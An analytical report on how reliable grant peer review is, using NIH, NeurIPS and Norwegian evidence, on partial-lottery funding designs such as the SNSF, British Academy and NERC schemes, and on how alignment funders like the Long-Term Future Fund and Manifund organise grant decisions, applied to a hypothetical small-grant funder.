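Grant proposals should be harder to judge than finished papers, because the results don't exist yet. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) describes four mock panels in which 42 experienced reviewers from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of medical research, scored 25 real cancer applications. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that agreement between the reviewers' scores before the meetings was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then compared 43 reviewers'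 individual ratings and written critiques of the 25 applications, and found no agreement in either. In *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), one of the researchers says that each reviewer was consistent, but that different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) uses a much larger experiment, in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 proposals for NIH's main research grant. Each proposal received about 26 reviews, compared with about three in practice. The paper estimates that the average score of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 would take twelve reviewers.

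### What more reviewers would buy

A standard formula, named after the psychologists Spearman and Brown, gives the reliability of an average of several reviewers. Suppose a share *r* of the variation in one reviewer's scores reflects something all reviewers see in the application, and the rest is particular to that reviewer. Averaging *k* reviewers keeps the common part and divides the rest by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore *r*/(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which is usually written

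*kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If one reviewer's reliability is 0.08, the combined reliability of three reviewers is 0.21 (0.24/1.16), and that of twelve is 0.51 (0.96/1.88). For the 150 shortlisted applicants, three reviewers each would mean 450 reviews, and twelve would mean 1,800. If each review takes an hour and costs $100, going from three reviewers to twelve raises the cost from $45,000 to $180,000, or from about 2% to 7.5% of the $2.4 million. The time is harder to find than the money, because 1,800 hours is roughly a working year for someone who understands alignment research.

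The reliability of an average score is also the expected correlation between the average scores of two separate reviewer groups of the same size. If each group had three reviewers, their lists of the best 40 applicants would share about 14 names, compared with 11 by chance. With twelve reviewers in each group, the lists would share about 20.

Unreliable scores predict less well, so adding reviewers also improves prediction, but the correlation with later research quality rises only with the square root of reliability. If the average of three reviews correlated at 0.2 with later quality, the average of twelve would correlate at about 0.31. Choosing the top-scoring 40 of the 150 would then raise average quality by 0.39 standard deviations instead of 0.25.

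### Were the applications too similar?

All 25 applications in the mock panels eventually won NIH funding, 16 of them at the first attempt. They therefore differed little in quality, and noise made up more of the variation in their scores (range restriction again). In a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications, good and bad, reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for three. Among only the best-scored two-thirds or so, the estimate fell to almost exactly zero. Selecting applications by the same scores whose reliability is in question exaggerates this fall, but range restriction does have a real effect. Also, with only two or three reviews per application, the usual statistical method can give an estimate of zero even when reviewers agree somewhat.

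The study by Forscher and colleagues had so many reviews of each proposal that it largely answers the statistical objection, but it only partly answers the objection about strong applications. NIH initially turned down half of the 48 proposals, which had much worse average scores than the other half, but funded them after revision. The study therefore shows how well reviewers separate good proposals from decent ones, but provides little evidence of how well they spot hopeless ones.

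*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) uses recent Norwegian data on applications of all qualities. It estimates the reliability of a single reviewer at 0.18 to 0.29, based on 134,991 reviews from four funders. The table compares the main studies. The figures for NSF and NeurIPS are calculated from the correlations between their two groups of reviewers.

| What reviewers judged | One reviewer | Average of three | Average of twelve |
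|---|---|---|---|
| NIH proposals that all won funding in the end | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Applications to four Norwegian funders | 0.18–0.29 | 0.40–0.55 | 0.72–0.83 |
| NSF proposals, half of them funded | about 0.3 | about 0.56 | about 0.84 |
| NeurIPS papers | about 0.3 | about 0.56 | about 0.84 |
| NIH applications of all qualities | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.86 |

The invented funder's shortlist probably falls in the middle. Screening has removed many weak applications, but it was too crude to ensure that the remaining 150 are equally good. With three reviewers per application, the funder can expect a reliability between about 0.2 and 0.56. At 0.56, two groups of reviewers who each chose 40 applications would agree on about 21, much like the NeurIPS committees.

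### When disagreement is useful

A funder may want reviewers who disagree. A mathematician and an engineer could give the same plan different scores because each noticed something the other was not qualified to see. Harnad considered some disagreement essential to science. The Norwegian data fit this view. Reviewers funders had picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members did, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted that they would disagree less.

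Forscher and colleagues cannot answer this argument, because their reviewers' scores do not show whether two specialists differed for good reasons. They did match reviewers to the subject of each proposal, so the reviewers did not simply lack expertise.

Reviewers' written comments provide better evidence. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to split the 2021 NeurIPS reviews into separate criticisms. Only about a third of one committee's criticisms also appeared in the other committee's reviews. The paper also estimated that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that a long series of reviewers would eventually find. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from reviewers noticing different things, so combining their comments is more useful than the scores suggest.

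The reviewed paper clearly contradicted about 18% of the criticisms that a reader could check. A language model made these judgements using the final versions of papers, so some of the criticisms may have been right until the authors fixed the fault. Even so, an average score gives a sound objection and a misreading the same weight. The funder should have someone check any factual objection that would lead it to reject an application, and a short email to the applicant will often settle the matter.

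### Do better scores lead to better research?

Agreement among reviewers is useful only if they agree on the right applicants. Li and Agha (2015; annotated in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*) studied 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH gives each application a percentile score, where 0 is best. Grants with scores about ten points worse had 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even among applicants with similar publication records, experience, past grants and institutions.

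Without any of those controls, a score ten points worse went with 19% fewer citations, so most of the relation between scores and citations remained after accounting for the applicant's CV. Reviewers seem to have learned something from the proposal itself. But these proposals came mostly from established scientists with detailed plans and often preliminary results, and a newcomer's plan gives reviewers less to learn from.

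Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much more negative conclusion from the same data. They looked only at the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity, and the AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

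Both results can hold because a researcher with data on a hundred thousand grants can precisely measure the average difference in citations between grants with better and worse scores, and still have almost no idea which of two grants will do better. In the analysis by Fang and colleagues, a grant with a score ten points better received about 96 more citations on average. This is a large difference, since the average grant in the full data received 291. But the standard deviation was 574, so other influences easily outweigh that difference in any single case. Leaving out the poorer scores also weakened the relation between scores and citations.

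The two teams mostly agree about the very best scores. Li and Agha found that the relation between scores and results was steepest there, and Fang and colleagues found that grants with scores of 2 or better received more citations than the rest. Among grants scored between 3 and 20, Fang and colleagues found no such advantage for better scores. They also suspect that part of the overall correlation is spurious, because citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while NIH became more selective, so later grants had both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha avoided this problem by comparing grants from the same year and review committee.

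Even a weak correlation between reviewers' scores and results can help a funder that chooses a whole group. The correlation is about 0.09 in the data used by Fang and colleagues. If scores predicted results that well among the invented funder's 150 applicants, choosing the 40 with the highest scores would raise average output by 0.11 standard deviations. If results were also as uneven as NIH's, that would be about 60 extra citations per grant, or a fifth of the average. A gain of that size justifies a few hours of review for each $60,000 grant, but not several days.

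Reviewers' scores for papers accepted at NeurIPS 2014 did not predict the papers' citations seven years later (a correlation of 0.05). Among rejected papers the correlation was 0.22. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers are good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. This is only partly convincing, because they could trace only 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and rejected papers covered a wider range of quality than accepted ones, which makes a correlation easier to find. Reviewers were also unreliable judges of what to reject, since the most-cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

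Li and Agha found almost the reverse. NIH panels were best at telling strong applications apart and did not help avoid rarely cited papers. But their data begin after NIH had rejected most weak applications. Neither study followed all applicants, funded and unfunded, as a funder would need to do to learn how many good people its reviewers turn away.

### Are reviewers biased against new ideas?

Li and Agha's findings count against the criticism that, when money is tight, NIH panels favour applicants who can guarantee results over those with original but risky ideas. A score ten points worse was associated with 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%, compared with 15% fewer citations overall, so the scores were better at predicting exceptional successes than ordinary ones. However, a highly cited paper may not be novel, and the data exclude any idea that a panel thought too strange to fund.

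There is better evidence that reviewers cannot agree on what is original. Forscher and colleagues estimated that a funder would need at least 17 reviewers to judge a proposal's significance with a reliability of 0.5, and innovation was also among the criteria on which reviewers agreed least. In 2014 NeurIPS asked reviewers to mark papers that were unusual enough to have a major impact. The two committees' answers correlated at only 0.27, about half the figure for overall quality. The marks predicted citations slightly (0.16), while the quality scores of accepted papers did not. A separate question about originality is therefore worth asking, even though reviewers' answers are noisy.

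Averaging can penalise new ideas even if most reviewers like them. Suppose reviewers score applications from 1 to 7, and a modest extension of existing work gets three 5s while an unusual idea gets 7, 6 and 1. The unusual idea loses, with an average of 4.7 against 5.0, because one very low score outweighs two high ones. If unusual ideas split reviewers more often, this will happen regularly. A funder that expects a few grants to produce most of the value should look again at any application with one very high score, although a single high score often just reflects a generous reviewer.

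Cortes and Lawrence point out that random mistakes have an advantage over consistent ones. An unusual applicant whom one panel rejects by chance may succeed with the next, but will never get through if every reviewer shares a prejudice against them.

AI reviewers could score applicants consistently but undervalue originality. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of language models usually judged papers more consistently than NeurIPS's human committees, although some pairs of models from different families agreed less than random judges would. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that AI reviewers give too much weight to technical soundness and too little to novelty. A funder that used one model to rank its shortlist would get very stable results, but might reject the same kind of original applicant every round.

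### Discussion, calibration and checklists

In the mock NIH panels, discussion settled disagreements only within each panel. Afterward, agreement among members of the same panel rose from 0.08 to 0.67, but agreement between the panels' final scores was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. In recordings of the meetings, Pier and colleagues saw reviewers challenge one another about whether a score matched their comments. Each panel seems to have developed its own sense of what the scores meant. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.575 when authors first saw their reviews and 0.586 at the end. In an earlier Finnish experiment, which gave 65 grant applications to two panels, discussion also did not make scores more reliable.

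The European Union's Marie Curie fellowships look like an exception. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* reports very high agreement among reviewers, even before they met, and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain it. If nearly every application gets a high score, reviewers' scores will be close even if they disagree about which application is best. Among the Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest differences between reviewers' scores but the lowest reliability (0.18), because its scores fell in such a narrow range.

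The invented funder should therefore collect every score before reviewers talk, and should not treat a friendly meeting as proof that the panel chose well. Discussion still helps correct mistakes, for example when one reviewer knows that someone has already run the proposed experiment.

Calibration, which adjusts for harsh and generous reviewers, is easy but helps little. Cortes and Lawrence attributed only about 9% of the variation in NeurIPS scores to reviewers' general harshness. In Norway, removing differences in harshness entirely would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5%. Most disagreement comes from how particular reviewers judge particular applications. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a recent Cochrane systematic review that found only ten controlled trials of reviewer training and no clear sign that any method works. More thorough reviews were associated with 6% less disagreement,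 though the funders had not assigned them at random.

Asking reviewers more specific questions looks more promising. Cortes and Lawrence suspected that reviewers disagreed partly because they weighted rigour, clarity, originality and importance differently when choosing a single score. They recommended scoring these separately and letting the organisers decide how to combine the scores.

Liu and colleagues built a checklist from past reviews. They kept only criticisms that a reader could verify in the paper, such as a missing comparison, and grouped similar ones into items. Two reviewers almost never raise the same item if items are very narrow, while very broad items apply to every paper. The best compromise was about 100 items, at which reviewers of the same paper overlapped most compared with reviewers of different papers. A language model then checks each new paper against the list and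 shows reviewers the results.

In a trial with 20 people, the checklist reduced the error in their rankings of papers from 0.48 to 0.22. In simulations with three AI reviewers, it reduced the error in scores by 58% for NeurIPS papers and 21% for ICLR papers. These effects are large, but the trial was small and measured error against the original NeurIPS ranking, which also came from reviewers. The trial therefore shows that a checklist helps people reproduce the judgments of a larger group, but it didn't test whether those judgments are right. A checklist can also distract reviewers from anything that isn't on it.

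A much shorter list would be enough for newcomers' plans. Reviewers could check whether the plan names a result that would count against the idea, includes a sensible comparison, overlaps with published work and fits the applicant's computing budget. They should score originality and importance separately, using a written example for each score.

### What a panel can judge about a newcomer

In the study by Forscher and colleagues, reviewers agreed most about the investigator, probably because papers and grants are easy to count. The reliability of this score was about 0.3 with three reviewers. When applicants have almost no record, reviewers may rely instead on universities and famous referees. The funder can discourage this by hiding institutions during the first reading and asking reviewers to score a finished piece of the applicant's work.

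Reviewers agree more about weak applications than strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* compared pairs of reviewers using a strict threshold for funding. Pairs reached the same funding decision on 81 to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35% of the best ones, and more expert reviewers agreed no more often. The strict threshold explains some of this gap, since two reviewers can differ widely about a poor application and still both reject it. Agreement on rejections is still enough for a funder that only has to decide whom to turn down.

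The next table shows how much the funder should trust a ranking based on three reviews. It gives the chance that three new reviewers would also place an applicant in their top 40, assuming scores are normally distributed.

| Rank in the first review | If reliability is 0.21 | If reliability is 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 41% | 70% |
| 30th | 33% | 43% |
| 50th | 29% | 33% |
| 100th | 23% | 15% |
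| 140th | 17% | 4% |

At the higher reliability, the panel can reject the bottom third with some confidence and fund the top ten or so without much further debate. At the lower reliability, even the applicant in fifth place would probably miss the second panel's list. In both cases, the applicants ranked thirtieth and fiftieth have similar chances, and their scores don't justify giving one of them $60,000 and the other nothing. The funder can find out which case applies by calculating the reliability from its own 450 scores before making any offers.

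## When to draw lots

When applicants' scores are too close to justify choosing between them, a funder can choose at random. In a partial lottery, reviewers set a quality threshold or a band of similar scores, and the funder draws the winners from the applications above the threshold or within the band. New Zealand's Health Research Council was the first major government funder to use one, in 2013. Funders in Switzerland, Germany, Austria, Britain and elsewhere have followed.

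### Before review, above a threshold or among close calls

A funder can hold the draw before anyone has judged the applications. A German foundation for university teaching has done this since 2023. In 2024 it received short outlines from 5,792 eligible applicants, drew 500 of them by lot, invited those 500 to write full proposals and funded 152 after peer review. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimated that the working time of everyone involved was worth €4.2 million, 68% less than under ordinary peer review. The estimate depends heavily on survey answers from 16% of applicants, including their guesses about whether they would have applied without a draw. Women's share of awards rose from 38% to 47%, but the 38% comes from an earlier first-come, first-served round.

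The invented funder would save much less by drawing lots, because its screening costs only about $5,000. A random draw would also miss many more of the best applicants than even a weak screen would.

In a threshold draw, reviewers decide only whether each application is good enough, and everyone who passes has the same chance of a grant. New Zealand uses this method for its Explorer Grants. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) object in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that it can reject an application and fund one that is clearly worse. If 90 of the invented funder's 150 shortlisted applicants passed, each would have a 44% chance of getting one of the 40 grants, and the funder would reject about 14 of its 25 strongest candidates.

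In a close-call draw, the funder avoids this by funding the strongest applications outright, rejecting the weakest and drawing lots only for those in between. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) does this for some of its fellowships. Luebber and colleagues describe the draw at Germany's Volkswagen Foundation as a tie-breaker at the end of review, whereas Goldberg and colleagues list it as a threshold draw. For grants of $60,000, a close-call draw is the better choice because the funder has good reason to trust its reviewers to identify the strongest and weakest applications.

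### How wide to make the band

Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, developed a way to set the band from the uncertainty in reviewers' scores. It starts with each application's expected rank:

expected rank = 1 + the sum, over all other applications, of the probability that the other one is better

If an application has three rivals, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 of being better, its expected rank is 2.6 (1 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2). A statistical model estimates these probabilities from the reviewers' scores, allowing for how much reviewers disagree and how strict each one is. The funder then orders the applications by expected rank and sets a provisional line at the expected rank of the last one it can afford. For each application, it also calculates a range that has a 50% chance of containing the true rank. If the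 range includes the line, the application goes into the draw.

Heyard and colleagues applied the method to SNSF fowships for recent doctoral graduates. The medicine panel discussed 14 proposals and had money for seven. The method would fund five, reject five and draw two winners from the other four. In science and engineering, it would also draw two winners from four proposals. The other three panels would not need a draw, so only 8 of the 79 proposals discussed would depend on chance. Heyard and colleagues call the 50% range a "political choice" that keeps the draws small.

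The Swiss panels had 14 to 29 members, while the hypothetical funder has three reviews per application. If its scores have a reliability of 0.56 and follow a normal distribution, under the Swiss rule it would fund about 20 applicants, reject 70 and draw 20 winners from the remaining 60. With a reliability of 0.21, 114 of the 150 applicants would go into the draw, and the funder should get more reviews instead. At the higher reliability, narrowing the range from 50% to 38% gives 25 clear acceptances, 80 clear rejections and a draw in which 45 applicants each have a one-in-three chance of getting one of 15 places. The 38% is only an example, and the funder has to decide how much it is willing to leave to chance.

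Any band of this kind has abrupt edges. The applicant ranked 25th is certain of a grant, those ranked 26th to 70th each have a one-in-three chance, and the 71st has none. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) tested existing designs on reviews from two machine-learning conferences and the SNSF, and found that changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points.

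They propose a draw in which the chance of winning rises linearly with the score, from zero at a lower cutoff to 100% at an upper one. The hypothetical funder could fund its top 17 applicants outright, reject the bottom 81 and draw 23 winners from the other 52. The applicant ranked 30th would have about a 67% chance, the 50th 30% and the 60th 13%. This is fairer to applicants near the cutoffs, but it relies more on exact scores and is harder to explain. With only three reviews per applicant, giving everyone in the band the same chance is a reasonable choice.

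### The British Academy's trial

The largest British trial is at the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, which introduced a threshold draw in 2022 for research grants of up to £10,000. In *The British Academy is trialling a new, fairer method*, Swain (2022) hoped the draw would reduce the work of assessors and applicants, treat under-represented groups more fairly and allow the Academy to give feedback. Assessors check the proposal's quality, the applicant's ability to carry it out, the method, the timescale and the costs. The Academy tells applicants who fail this assessment which criteria they missed, and tells those who lose the draw that their applications were fundable, according to its *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026-2027*.

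The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 a round to over 1,100. About 60% have passed the threshold in each round. The Academy funded 231 of 1,116 applications (21%) in 2024–25, 212 of 1,200 (18%) in the next round, and 244 of just over 1,200 (19%) in 2025–26. If 60% passed each time, applicants in the draw had about a 29 to 34% chance of being funded, similar to the chance for the invented funder's 45 applicants.

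The mix of applicants and winners also changed. The table combines the Academy's figures with figures for the first four rounds that its chief executive, Hetan Shah, gave in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

| Group and source | Applications before | Applications after | Awards before | Awards after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British (British Academy) | 13% | 19% | 11% | 17% |
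| Black or Black British (British Academy) | 3% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| All non-white (Times Higher Education) | 25% | 35% | 19% | 34% |

A group's share of awards can rise because more of its members apply or because its applicants succeed more often. Before the trial, the Asian share of awards was 85% of the Asian share of applications. If that ratio had stayed the same, the rise in the Asian share of applications would have brought the share of awards to 16%, so the change in applicants accounts for about five of the six percentage points gained. By the same calculation, the change in applicants accounts for only about half of the 15-point rise for all non-white applicants. The figures cover different groups and periods, and luck in the draws may explain some of the difference.

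Other evidence also suggests that the change in who applied mattered more. At the launch, Campus Morning Mail's *Brits trial lucky dip for research funding* reported that Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke had analysed earlier rounds and found that random allocation would not have changed the distribution of awards by gender, ethnicity, institution or geography. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared applications for the small grants with those for two Academy fellowships, before and after the switch. They found that about 500 more people applied each year, with an especially large rise among Asian and British Asian applicants. Emond works for the Academy. The Academy began giving feedback when it introduced the draw, so the draw may not be the only reason more people applied.

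The trial does not yet show whether the draw picks better or worse research. The Academy has extended it to 2028, partly because the grants last up to two years. The grants cover costs such as travel and data but not researchers' own time, so losing the draw matters less than it would if a year's income depended on it.

### A draw cannot help people who never reach it

Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) has used a close-call draw since 2023 and has made 112 awards from 606 applications. Its parent body, UKRI (2025), found that differences in award rates by sex, ethnicity and disability were typically about half as large as under the scheme's predecessors. This reduction could be due to chance or to the many other changes NERC made at the same time.

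The draws also favoured under-represented groups by chance. UKRI's *NERC ‘Pushing the Frontiers’* (2025) estimates that more typical draws would have left gaps of about 4 percentage points for sex, 12 for ethnicity and 8 for disability, compared with actual gaps of about 2, 9 and 7. Even a draw among all fundable proposals would have changed little, because reviewers had judged a disproportionate number of these groups' proposals uncompetitive.

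A draw doesn't help newcomers if reviewers rank them too low to enter it. Fewer than five applicants were under 30, and none of them reached the draw. The share of applicants in their thirties fell from 30% to 24%, probably because the new scheme had no separate provision for new investigators. A funder that wants to support people without a track record has to change what its reviewers look for before it adds a draw.

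### Proposal writing as a wasteful contest

A draw may also save applicants' time. Applicants compete partly by polishing their proposals, and each has to keep polishing because the others do, even if it adds nothing to the research. Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom modelled proposal writing as a wasteful contest of this kind in 2019, and Goldberg and colleagues cite their work on how randomisation can reduce over-preparation.

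Suppose 45 equally good applicants compete for 15 grants, and winning is worth $6,000 more to each of them than their next-best option. A one-in-three chance of winning is then worth $2,000. In the extreme case, each applicant spends $2,000 worth of time applying, or 40 hours at $50 an hour. The total is $90,000, as much as the 15 winners gain. In a threshold draw, polishing an application beyond the threshold doesn't improve its chances. If reaching the threshold takes ten hours, the total cost falls to $22,500.

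A close-call draw saves applicants less time than a threshold draw, because improving a proposal can still move someone above the band, from a one-in-three chance to a certain grant. But a threshold draw can attract more applicants. The British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reported 1,702 applications in the first two rounds, 32% more than in the previous year, which implies about 645 a round before the trial. With 1,200 a round, applicants as a group save time only if each spends at least 46% less time than before.

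### What applicants think of draws

Applicants tend to accept draws. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports that most surveyed applicants to New Zealand's scheme agreed with random selection. The SNSF had received neither complaints nor praise by early 2021. Shah told Times Higher Education that early-career academics seemed to like the Academy's system because they could tell their departments they had passed the quality test and only lost the draw.

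Luebber and colleagues found the German applicants almost evenly split between a draw before review (49.6%) and ordinary peer review (47.8%). While 84% favoured the draw for its lighter workload, only 35% favoured it on fairness and 25% on the quality of the projects it would fund. Applicants might think better of a close-call draw, which ignores quality only where reviewers can't see a clear difference.

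### What the 45-for-15 draw costs

Funders shouldn't expect a draw to pick better people than the scores would. Goldberg and colleagues prove in their 2025 paper that if a funder knows exactly how scores relate to quality, some fixed choice always does at least as well as a random one. They favour randomising because funders don't know this, and a draw limits the damage if the ranking is badly wrong. For example, reviewers might share a prejudice that pushes the same kind of applicant just below the funding line every year.

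In the invented round, drawing lots would lower research quality only slightly. If scores correlate at 0.2 with later research quality, 15 grants drawn at random from the band would average 0.06 standard deviations lower in quality than grants to the band's 15 highest scorers. Over all 40 grants, the draw would lose about 9% of the benefit of selecting by score.

However, funding the next 15 on the list takes no reviewer time either. The draw saves time only if the funder would otherwise hold a meeting. If five people discussed each of 45 applications for ten minutes, the meeting would take 37.5 hours of their combined time. In experiments, discussion hasn't made panels' scores more reliable.

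More reviews would be better than a meeting or a draw. Having three new reviewers score each of the 45 would take 135 hours and cost $13,500, or 1.5% of the $900,000 at stake. If their average scores also correlate at 0.2 with later quality, choosing by the new scores would improve the 15 grants by about 0.12 to 0.18 standard deviations over a draw. If results are as uneven as those of NIH grants, the gain per grant would be worth roughly a quarter to a third of an average grant's output.

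A funder that can find expert reviewers should use them first, and draw lots only once the remaining applicants are too close to separate. Many funders will reach that point early, because expert time in alignment is often scarcer than money. A draw also lets the funder compare winners and losers fairly, which helps it find out what its grants achieve.

### Objections in alignment's case

Alignment funders often have few applicants. If 12 people apply for four grants, there may be too few close calls to justify a draw. In a larger draw, a topic can still go unfunded by chance. If 45 applicants enter a draw for 15 grants and three of them work on the same neglected problem, there is a 29% chance that none of the three will win. The funder can prevent this by holding separate draws for different research areas, as long as it fixes the areas and the number of places in each before it sees the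 scores.

A one-in-three chance of $60,000 might also worsen adverse selection by attracting people with weak projects. The British Academy's pass rate stayed at about 60% as its pool grew, which is mildly reassuring, though assessors may have adjusted their standards. In a close-call draw, weak applicants still have to score well enough to reach the band. If eight reached it by luck and joined the 45, everyone's chance would fall from 33% to 28%, and about two grants would go to weak projects. Ranking by the same noisy scores would not reliably keep them out. Asking applicants which funders have turned them down, and asking those funders why, would help more.

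A draw gives a dangerous project the same chance as a safe one, so the funder should have someone who understands the risks read all 70 applications that could still win and remove any the funder would regret supporting. The funder should require a written reason for each removal, because reviewers could otherwise use the veto against people or ideas they merely dislike.

Private knowledge about applicants is a more serious difficulty. In a field this small, a reviewer may have supervised an applicant or seen them abandon a project. MATS mentors often wanted trainees one of them already knew, even when those trainees had failed the ordinary screening. If such knowledge correlated at 0.3 with later quality among the 45, using it to choose the 15 grantees would raise their average quality by about 0.33 standard deviations, more than five times the gain from using the original scores. The funder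 should collect this knowledge in writing before it sets the band. To avoid favouring insiders, it should ask every applicant's referee the same questions.

Like an average score, a draw also doesn't account for one reviewer's strong enthusiasm. The funder could set aside three of the 15 places for applications that a reviewer champions by name. That would leave 42 people in the draw for 12 places, a 29% chance each. Each reviewer should get at most one pick, so that no single reviewer can fill all three places.

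### Running the draw

For the invented funder, the whole procedure has six steps.

1. Publish the rules before applications open, including how the funder will set the band and what it will leave to chance.
2. Collect every score before reviewers talk, calculate the reliability and draw the provisional line at the 40th applicant.
3. Sort the applicants into 25 acceptances, 80 rejections and 45 close calls. If the band is much wider than that, get more reviews.
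4. Check the 70 remaining applications for possible harm, factual mistakes by reviewers, conflicts of interest and money the applicant has already received elsewhere.
5. Hold the draw in front of a witness. The SNSF publicly draws papers from a glass jar. It is best to draw all 45 names in order, so that the 16th can take the place of a winner who accepts a job.
6. Tell the 30 who lose that their applications were good enough and that chance decided.

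The funder also needs a rule for people who want to reapply. The British Academy lets applicants who lose the draw resubmit the same proposal once, but they have to pass the threshold again and, from the 2026–27 round, skip a full round first. A newcomer without a salary could lose their chance to enter the field during that wait. The invented funder could instead enter the 30 applications directly in its next draw and, with the applicants' permission, send them to other funders in the meantime.

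## Who should make the decision

Someone has to pick the reviewers, decide which applicants enter the draw and take responsibility for grants that go wrong. Alignment funders have given this job to committees, full-time staff, individual regrantors and evaluators shared by several donors. Nobody seems to have tested two of these arrangements on the same applicants, so the evidence is mostly funders' own records and arguments from people who worked for those funders.

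### The Long-Term Future Fund's committee

For years, someone with an alignment project and no connections could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund at any time. EA Funds, which housed it, counts more than 820 grants between 2017 and the fund's closure in August 2026. They totalled just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000. Most committee members spent the bulk of their time on other work, such as research or running organisations.

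*Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) describes how the fund's members chose grants through a mixture of independent voting and discussion until they agreed. Later, one manager investigated each application and scored it from –5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold. Since the extra scores were optional, some decisions probably depended on one person's view.

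The fund's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023 lists 327 grants worth $12.16 million and an acceptance rate of 37%, which implies roughly 870 applications. The invented funder will accept one applicant in fifteen, so more of its mistakes will be rejections, and most of those will go unnoticed.

### Part-time researchers or full-time staff

Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, defended its model while closing the fund. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, he argues that to spend billions well, the field needs people who notice underrated ideas and act on them more than it needs extra hours from evaluators. He thinks full-time grantmakers have too little contact with technical work and with building organisations. Few understand any area deeply without many years in it, so they struggle to back ideas that others look down on.

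He and the other managers also left because they had work they considered more valuable. This is a weakness of the part-time model, because the people best able to judge research usually have their own projects to work on.

Parikh's last reason was legal. The fund belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and many of the grants he liked best, including some to individuals and companies, created legal risk for it. He increasingly limited himself to grants the charity could easily handle, so the host organisation was influencing decisions before the committee voted. A new funder should find out which grants its lawyers will allow before it invites applications.

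EA Funds replaced the committee with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and is hiring a full-time officer. Its typical grant is $10,000 to $150,000 (EA Funds, *Transformative AI Fund*). The main argument for full-time staff is that they can answer quickly and reliably, since applicants left waiting may take a safer job. Staff who see thousands of applications and follow the results should also learn what usually goes wrong.

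EA Funds' main example is its own Animal Welfare Fund, which hired a full-time head and then raised a lot of money. That suggests full-time staff are good at raising money, which is a different skill from choosing grants. The new fund has promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026, and asks people to judge it by them.

Parikh accepts that dedicated staff help greatly in processing small grants, which are what the invented funder makes, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The funder's round needs about 575 hours of reading, calls and reviews, or roughly a third of one person's working year. But one officer cannot supply three independent reviews of each application, and would seldom know enough about every topic. One full-time person could sensibly run the round and keep it on schedule, while working researchers are paid to score the applications. The US energy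 research agency ARPA-E compromises differently. It hires technical experts as programme directors for about three years at a time, so they arrive with recent experience and leave before it is out of date.

### One person with a budget

A regrantor can award grants from a budget without anyone else's agreement. Manifund has run a regranting programme for AI safety every year since 2023, with individual budgets ranging from $50,000 to $400,000. In 2025 its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, an average of about $154,000 each. For 2026 Manifund wanted at least another $2 million. Regrantors would start with $100,000 each, and those who made exciting grants would get more. With $5 million, Manifund would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and try out 20 others with $50,000 each.

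Manifund argues mainly that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k". Most people in the field know of a few good opportunities that others have missed, and a professional who must give away millions soon runs out of them. Manifund also argues that adding regrantors is easier than hiring and managing staff, and that regranting trains people. Joel Becker, for example, began as a regrantor in 2023 and later joined the evaluation organisation METR.

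The best-documented case is a 2023 project by Jesse Hoogland and colleagues, who went on to found the research group Timaeus. Four regrantors gave it $143,200, including Evan Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland at MATS. Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, calls this the sweet spot for regranting, because donors who trust Hubinger's judgement can benefit from what he privately knows. Hoogland said the money let the team start months earlier. Richardson, who works for Manifund, thinks the team would probably have found other funding, so the grant mainly helped it start sooner.

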